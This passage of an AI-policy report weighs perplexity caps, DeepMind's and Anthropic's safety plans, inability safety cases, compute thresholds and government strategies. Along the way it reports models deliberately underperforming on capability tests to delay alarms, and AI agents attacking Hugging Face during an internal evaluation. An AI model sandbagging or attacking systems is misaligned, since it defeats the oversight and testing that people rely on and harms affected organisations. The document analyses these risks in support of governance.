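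A related problem for triggers based on ability is that a model may deliberately do badly on tests. By the formula, a model that shows only half of its true task length hides one doubling, which delays the alarm by about four months. To allow for this, testers can divide the trigger by the largest factor by which they think a model could understate its task length.

Testing at release would be too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal evaluation, so a trigger tied to product launches would have missed them.

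### The dispute over perplexity

One way to avoid relying on a model's cooperation is to measure how well it predicts text during pretraining, before anyone has trained it to act as an agent. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token that actually appeared, its loss over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using this as a measure for shared limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%. Developers would agree not to pass some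 limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading chains of thought.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

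There is strong evidence that capability can rise a lot without a fall in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimated that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the most advanced closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

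Halving the pace of progress would still help a planner a lot. If the doubling time for task length rose from 129 days to 258, the trigger for a one-year measure would rise from 24 hours to 63. But Ivanov's estimate comes from a period without a cap, and laboratories under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 eleven months apart, and the 22-point gap between them equals more than three years of progress at Ivanov's rate.

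A laboratory near a perplexity limit would also have an incentive to game the limit by making its model look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle with an unusual training objective that raises perplexity for reasons a laboratory could defend.

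Comparisons between laboratories are easier to fix. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, the one that splits it into 120 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0 and the one that splits it into 160 has a loss per token of 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the discrepancy, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test texts.

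They are more worried that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary slowdown gives people more time.

A deeper weakness of perplexity as a trigger is that the formula needs a dangerous level, and nobody knows which loss is dangerous. Pachocki does not claim to know what abilities will appear at 0.68, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the curve. People can at least relate task length to a particular harm. Perplexity is also tied to systems that predict text. LeCun's proposed architecture assigns no probabilities to words, so it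 would have no perplexity to limit.

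## What laboratories and governments assume in their current plans

A cap on perplexity would work only while AI systems predict text, and many current laboratory and government plans depend on similar guesses about future AI. Laboratories plan mainly for the continuation world. Most government strategies are meant to be useful in any world, but some laws assume that ability comes from scaling. The replacement world gets the least attention because planners tend to imagine that AI progress will either continue or stop.

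### Google DeepMind's bet on the current paradigm

Google DeepMind published its assumptions along with its plan, so outsiders can check one against the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on five:

1. Developers will keep building the most capable AI within the current paradigm.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
3. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
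4. AI may speed up AI research, so progress could accelerate.
5. Ability will not jump suddenly unless inputs such as computing power do too.

DeepMind's plan covers misuse, where a person uses AI to cause harm, and misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. DeepMind wants to counter misuse with tests for dangerous abilities, tight security and limits on who can use a model. For misalignment, it wants better supervision during training, with monitoring and access controls in case the training fails.

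DeepMind considers two ways the first assumption could be wrong: progress could hit a wall, or a new paradigm could replace the current one.

DeepMind's argument against expecting AI progress to stall starts with growth in computing power and better algorithms. The computing power behind the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. DeepMind cites a study that looked for bottlenecks in electricity, chips, data and the speed of each training step, and found that this growth could plausibly continue until 2030. A single run could then use about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. Better algorithms had also halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over five years at these rates, computing power would grow about 1,000-fold, and better algorithms would multiply its effect by about another 180. If prediction error follows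 a power law in computing power with an exponent of 0.05, the two together would cut it by about 45%.

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still doubt that a 45% cut in prediction error produces general intelligence. DeepMind answers that it would be surprising if scaling stopped bringing meaningful gains, given its good record. That forecast covers the five years from 2025 and has held up well so far.

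The argument that current methods won't be replaced is mostly economic. Companies have spent heavily on chips and staff suited to these methods, and have little reason to abandon them while they work. DeepMind also knew of no alternative that came close. It admits that rising costs could push investors towards something cheaper, and LeCun's company has since raised over $1 billion. A bigger weakness is that the economic argument depends on scaling continuing to work. If scaling stopped working, replacement would become more likely because companies would have a strong reason to look for a new architecture.

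DeepMind expects its plan to "fail relatively gracefully" if progress stalls, because the dangers it prepares for would also recede. If a new paradigm takes over, many parts of the plan would no longer fit and DeepMind would have to rethink it fundamentally. The first judgement is right if the plateau lasts. In the scenario where a new paradigm takes over, however, progress stalls before the new architecture arrives. The plan would look unnecessary for some years, and a laboratory that cut its safety staff during that time would have to rebuild the team and the plan at once.

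DeepMind also defines "current paradigm" broadly, as learning and search that improve with more data, more computing power and better algorithms. The definition excludes systems that barely learn at all and digital copies of human minds, for example. LeCun's JEPA learns from data and searches for plans, so it would count as part of the current paradigm. This breadth makes the assumption more likely to hold than it seems, but less useful, because the paradigm could continue while important safety methods stopped working. One of DeepMind's ideas for supervising very capable AI is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, which would fail if the models couldn't produce arguments a person can follow. Treating the model as an untrusted employee with restricted access would work with any architecture.

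The second assumption, that there is no ceiling at human level, rests partly on games. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. With that gap, the program should score about 98.8% against the strongest human player in history. DeepMind adds that AI systems are becoming more general and that it knows of no principled reason for them to stop at human level. Chess is a poor guide to research, where nobody can define a win so clearly. But the plan depends little on this assumption, since thousands of fast copies of a system with ordinary human ability could do things no person can. If the assumption is wrong, DeepMind will have wasted a fairly modest amount of effort building AI overseers for systems that people could have supervised with less help.

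### A ceiling claim inside DeepMind's plan

DeepMind leaves some risks for later, and it uses a ceiling claim to justify deferring one of them, goal drift. An AI system that learned a great deal while in use might come to understand the world in new terms, and the goals it had acquired in the old terms might change as a result. Safety training would then offer little protection, because the system would no longer be much like the one its developers trained.

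DeepMind gave three reasons to think this was still some way off. A 2020 analysis had predicted that AI would lag far behind people at learning how to learn. Chollet's ARC-AGI test, which measures a similar skill, was easy for people and hard for AI. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved that the parallel design that makes transformers fast to train also removes much of their capacity for step-by-step computation. DeepMind took this proof to suggest that powerful enough reasoning "may not arise without significant architectural innovation".

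The second and third reasons are much weaker now. The theorem does not limit a model that writes a long enough chain of thought, and AI systems have since scored above 90% on both the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 tests. This does not show that goals drift in practice, but DeepMind said it was important to keep monitoring this kind of learning to notice when goal drift became more plausible. By that standard, the decision to defer the issue is due for review.

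### Anthropic's portfolio and its roadmap

Anthropic's original plan hedges against a different uncertainty, which is how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but enough research can prevent it, so Anthropic expects its own research to matter most there. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make such systems safe, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and raise the alarm.

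This portfolio covers easy and hard versions of the safety problem, but all of them assume that advanced AI will arrive. Anthropic thought rapid progress was "more likely than not" to continue, though it acknowledged that its work on AI might bias its judgment. Part of its evidence was that researchers had already overcome several expected obstacles. In 2019 its founders had thought that any of five problems might stop progress: handling images as well as text, logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer between tasks and long-term memory. By 2023 they considered the first two solved.

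Some of the bets in Anthropic's portfolio interfere with each other. Training ever more capable models helps in the intermediate scenario by giving safety researchers something realistic to study, but in the pessimistic scenario it brings disaster closer. Partly training a model would not resolve this conflict. Anthropic recognises the trade-off and also warns that a pessimistic world may look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so waiting to find out which scenario is real would be dangerous.

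Anthropic's newer plan, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is much more specific. In the version updated on 19 October 2026, the company considers it plausible that from early 2027 its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Most of the roadmap's goals concern security and monitoring. By January 2027 Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. By July it wants to have made most of a long list of security improvements.

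Some of this work has gone well. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the company's safeguards against biological weapons and compared it with people competing for bounties. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of parameters.

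Anthropic's timetable assumes that current models will keep improving, but most of its goals do not depend on this. Secure computers, good records and experienced red teams would still be useful if current models stopped improving or another design replaced them, although classifiers that screen text might need rebuilding. If AI progress slows, Anthropic will mainly have finished its security work earlier than necessary.

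The timetable is harder to defend. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time its systems can automate top research teams, but that could happen in early 2027, before its largest security goal is due in July. Lead times have also been hard to predict. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from May to September 2026 to concentrate on the longer list. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had tested prototypes and planned to move some systems into isolated environments soon. The company learned more about the lead time from small-scale trials than from its initial discussions.

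Alignment is the least developed part of the roadmap. Anthropic has retired its goal of upholding the document that describes how its models should behave, while it considers which goals would work best. Part of that goal was an extra check on a sample of training data. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it was sensible to stop running it. But the roadmap now has no alignment goal except a promise to keep the public version of the document up to date, even though alignment was the main subject of the 2023 portfolio.

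### Safety cases that rest on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The simplest kind, an inability case, tries to show that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. In April 2025, DeepMind considered inability cases appropriate for the models of the time but thought they "may stop applying soon". Anthropic's models now do long stretches of technical work on their own, and the company no longer relies on inability cases for sabotage. It judges the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be very low based on alignment assessments and monitoring.

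A typical inability case has four steps:

1. Causing the harm would require a certain ability, such as carrying out a long cyberattack without help.
2. The model failed a test of that ability.
3. It would have passed if it had the ability, because the test was fair, the testers gave it good tools and it was trying.
4. Nobody will give it the ability later, for example by connecting it to better software.

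A ceiling claim could replace the second and third steps, because if no transformer can do something, a developer does not need to test whether a particular one can. Such a claim appeals to developers because it would also cover next year's model, whereas test results apply only to the model tested.

Suppose a laboratory thinks a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. It has a test that detects the ability 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1.1%. Suppose there is also an argument, with an 80% chance of being right, that current architectures have a ceiling that rules out the ability, and that the 10% figure still applies if the argument is wrong. The argument alone lowers the chance to 2%, and the argument and a passed test together lower it to about 0.2%. A plausible ceiling claim is therefore a good reason to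 have more confidence in a clean test result. A laboratory that skipped the test because of the claim would accept about ten times as much risk as one that used both.

The first step deserves as much scrutiny as the ceiling claim. An inability case for a single agent would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents carried out together.

### Laws that count computing power

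The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use computing power to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. SB 53 sets its line at 10²⁶. For a standard transformer, the number of operations is roughly

*C* = 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would be over the line in Europe but not in California.

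The main advantage of such a rule is that developers can work out before training whether it applies to them. Tests of a model's abilities come later and are easier to dispute. But the rule assumes that ability depends mainly on the computing power used in training, which is the central idea behind scaling.

Even in the continuation world, a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate DeepMind uses, it falls to an eighth in two years. Developers could then build a model that stays below the threshold but performs as well as an older one above it. Neither law's threshold counts the computing power used to run a model after training, so the time OpenAI's agents spent solving the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, would not count.

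Compute thresholds would be less reliable in the replacement world, where a new architecture that learned from much less data might reach a dangerous level with a hundredth of the computing power. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A system that produced plans of action instead might not fit that description, although the AI Act's own definition is broader. In a lasting plateau, the thresholds would cover too many models, because cheaper chips would let more and more companies exceed them with models no more dangerous than those already in use.

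Both laws allow for correction. The European Commission can designate a risky model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them. The European approach is better suited to a sudden change of architecture, provided that the Commission notices the change.

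### Duties that depend on harm

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU likewise requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Incident reports are useful whatever kind of system caused the incident, so these requirements seem suited to a period when experts disagree about the limits of current architectures.

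These reporting duties apply only to developers above the computing thresholds. If a company caused a disaster with an efficient new system that took 10²⁴ operations to train, SB 53 might not require it to report anything. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to report severe harm regardless of how much computing power they used. The EU already does something similar in its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which require reports of serious incidents regardless of the computing power used in training.

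Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report serious attacks on them within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and managed IT providers. The rule would apply whatever software the attacker used, so no change in AI could make it obsolete. However, the bill does not yet cover the government's own services. An attack in November hit the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools, but the government has so far promised only to review whether to include them.

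*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most AI risk standards, including two published as recently as 2023, assume narrow systems, each built for a particular job. An early step in applying these standards is to state what the system is for. That is easy for software that reads X-rays and very hard for a model that people use for almost anything. Today's rules could become similarly hard to apply if developers switch from LLMs to a different kind of system.

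### Strategies for governments that do not want to bet

Several American proposals try not to depend on a predicted date or a particular technology. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that national security leaders should be ready for an AI-driven crisis this decade, however much or little they expect from AI. Officials could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst those forces might bring.

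Setting a budget by assuming the worst has the same flaw as any rule based only on the largest loss. Assuming the worst works much better for choosing what to rehearse, because a contingency plan takes a few people's time and can go unused if AI progress reaches a lasting plateau.

A second RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), takes its name from nuclear strategy, in which a country that can ride out an attack has less reason to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller worry about governments racing because they expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it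 down.

Preparing to absorb surprises makes sense whether current architectures continue or are replaced, because a country that can absorb a surprise does not need to know which architecture will cause it. The strategy would fail if a first mover gained a decisive advantage, because other countries could not recover. If AI progress reached a lasting plateau, some of the military spending would be wasted.

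In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson, also at RAND, pays more attention to ordinary failures. Jackson borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, and argues that putting AI agents into such systems should lead to "normal AI accidents". Jackson cites a survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

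Jackson's main argument is that countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the damage it causes. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 20. Eight years after the first country started, their net totals are equal, and from then on the second is ahead. Resilience can therefore make a country more competitive as well as safer, which may persuade governments that have no interest in AI safety for its own sake.

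This strategy depends more on how people use AI than on how developers build it, so it remains useful after almost any change of architecture. It is particularly well suited to a lasting plateau. Jackson's reasoning works best for the many outcomes between abundance and catastrophe. It is much less useful against an accident from which a country could not recover, where preventing the development or release of a system matters most.

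The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol in September 2025. The participants disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive but largely agreed on the value of "no-regrets" actions, which improve preparedness without requiring a confident forecast. The federation drew up six options:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, instead of by benchmark scores;
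- build the government's own capacity to test models;
- rehearse scenarios such as misuse by terrorists or loss of control;
- set up trusted channels through which AI developers share information and report incidents;
- create a central office for AI risk, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center;
- coordinate with allies, especially those that supply the AI industry.

"No regret" is too strong a name for these options. An option has no regret only if it is the best available in every scenario, and in some scenarios a new central office would cost more than it was worth. "Low regret" would be more accurate and would remind officials to compare prices. Testing capacity and reporting channels are probably the best value on the list because governments need them for today's models. The central office has the weakest case because it would take years to set up, and if AI progress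 reached a lasting plateau, it might have little to do that existing agencies could not.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan forecast how institutions will respond to AI. Two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI might find a promising drug within days, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to speed them up.

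They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and have started testing it, though expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in the first trials. Like Epoch AI, they see a growing gap between tasks that a program can check and open-ended ones. They favour responding with a wide range of defences, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

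This position is compatible with current architectures continuing to improve, being replaced or reaching a plateau. It would fail if very capable AI could get around the institutions that now slow its adoption. A more immediate problem is that slow adoption delays benefits more than it delays attacks. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on a new system, while a criminal only has to download one. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they can answer that this imbalance is why resilience should come first. But resilience also takes time to build, and it depends on the same slow institutions.

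### Scenarios that sort the future by speed

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes several paths for AI progress to 2030 without choosing among them. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research.

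*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a similar exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. Its five paths are also about speed. The last column of the table adds the worlds each path could belong to.

| Path to 2030 | Possible cause | Worlds it could belong to |
|---|---|---|
| Stall: AI hardly improves | A huge cyber incident or other global catastrophe | Lasting plateau, or the early years of replacement |
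| Plateau: large gains, then slower progress in key areas | Natural bottlenecks or policy decisions | Lasting plateau, or the early years of replacement |
| Fast: rapid improvement continues | Recent trends persist | Continuation, or a quick replacement |
| Accelerating: AI reaches human level or beyond | AI automates AI research | Continuation, or a quick replacement |
| Exponential: AI far exceeds people | Many human-level systems work together | Continuation, or a quick replacement |

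The first two paths each contain two possible worlds that call for different policies. For a stall, the workshop suggested promoting adoption and strengthening cyber defences, which is good advice if the plateau lasts. If a new architecture will replace the current one, a government also needs people testing rival architectures, because progress could resume at any time. The simplest improvement would be to add a sixth path in which AI levels off until about 2030 and then advances quickly with a new design.

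Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prepare immediately for AGI or superintelligence within five years. One recommendation is to prevent anyone from developing either until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Even if no one can build such a system, a ban defined broadly enough to cover an unknown architecture would probably also block harmless research.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

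Britain wants an international agreement that does not depend on any particular kind of AI. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a four-part "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

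Governments could apply the second and third parts to any architecture, and most of the strategies above recommend something similar. The first part is much harder, because countries can agree that people must always be able to intervene, but researchers do not yet know how to guarantee it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, current safety methods have "significant limitations" and nobody can reliably show that they will work on more powerful systems. Showing this would be even harder for an unfamiliar architecture.

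Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, but the evidence he gave Parliament was more cautious. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the hearing, records him reading from a letter by the Institute. In it, the Institute told him that AI companies already use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development, but called how far it will go "highly uncertain". The Compact does not depend on the answer, since reporting and independent checks would be worth having either way.

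### Where the money goes

These plans are difficult to compare with an ideal division of effort because their public versions include little about money. DeepMind and Anthropic name their priorities but don't give the share of the budget each priority receives or the probability they assign to each scenario. Without revealing any secrets, a laboratory could publish how much it spends on safety work that would lose most of its value under a new architecture, and how much it spends on everything else.

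According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain's latest Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the previous spending review. The announcement does not divide the money among these purposes or among the three possible futures. All of this work would be useful in any of the three.

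Mengesha found that crisis response is neglected, which gives a rough idea of where effort goes but not of how much money is spent. Mengesha attributes the neglect to the fact that preparing for a crisis benefits everyone but burdens whoever slows down or keeps resources in reserve, so each company prefers to leave the work to others. Anthropic has reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without them.

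Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must jointly contribute enough money to avert a disaster. When they don't know where the danger point lies, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. Laboratories and governments are in much the same position because the dispute over AI architectures prevents them from agreeing on how close the danger is. Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans would give each of them less reason to assume that the others will do nothing.
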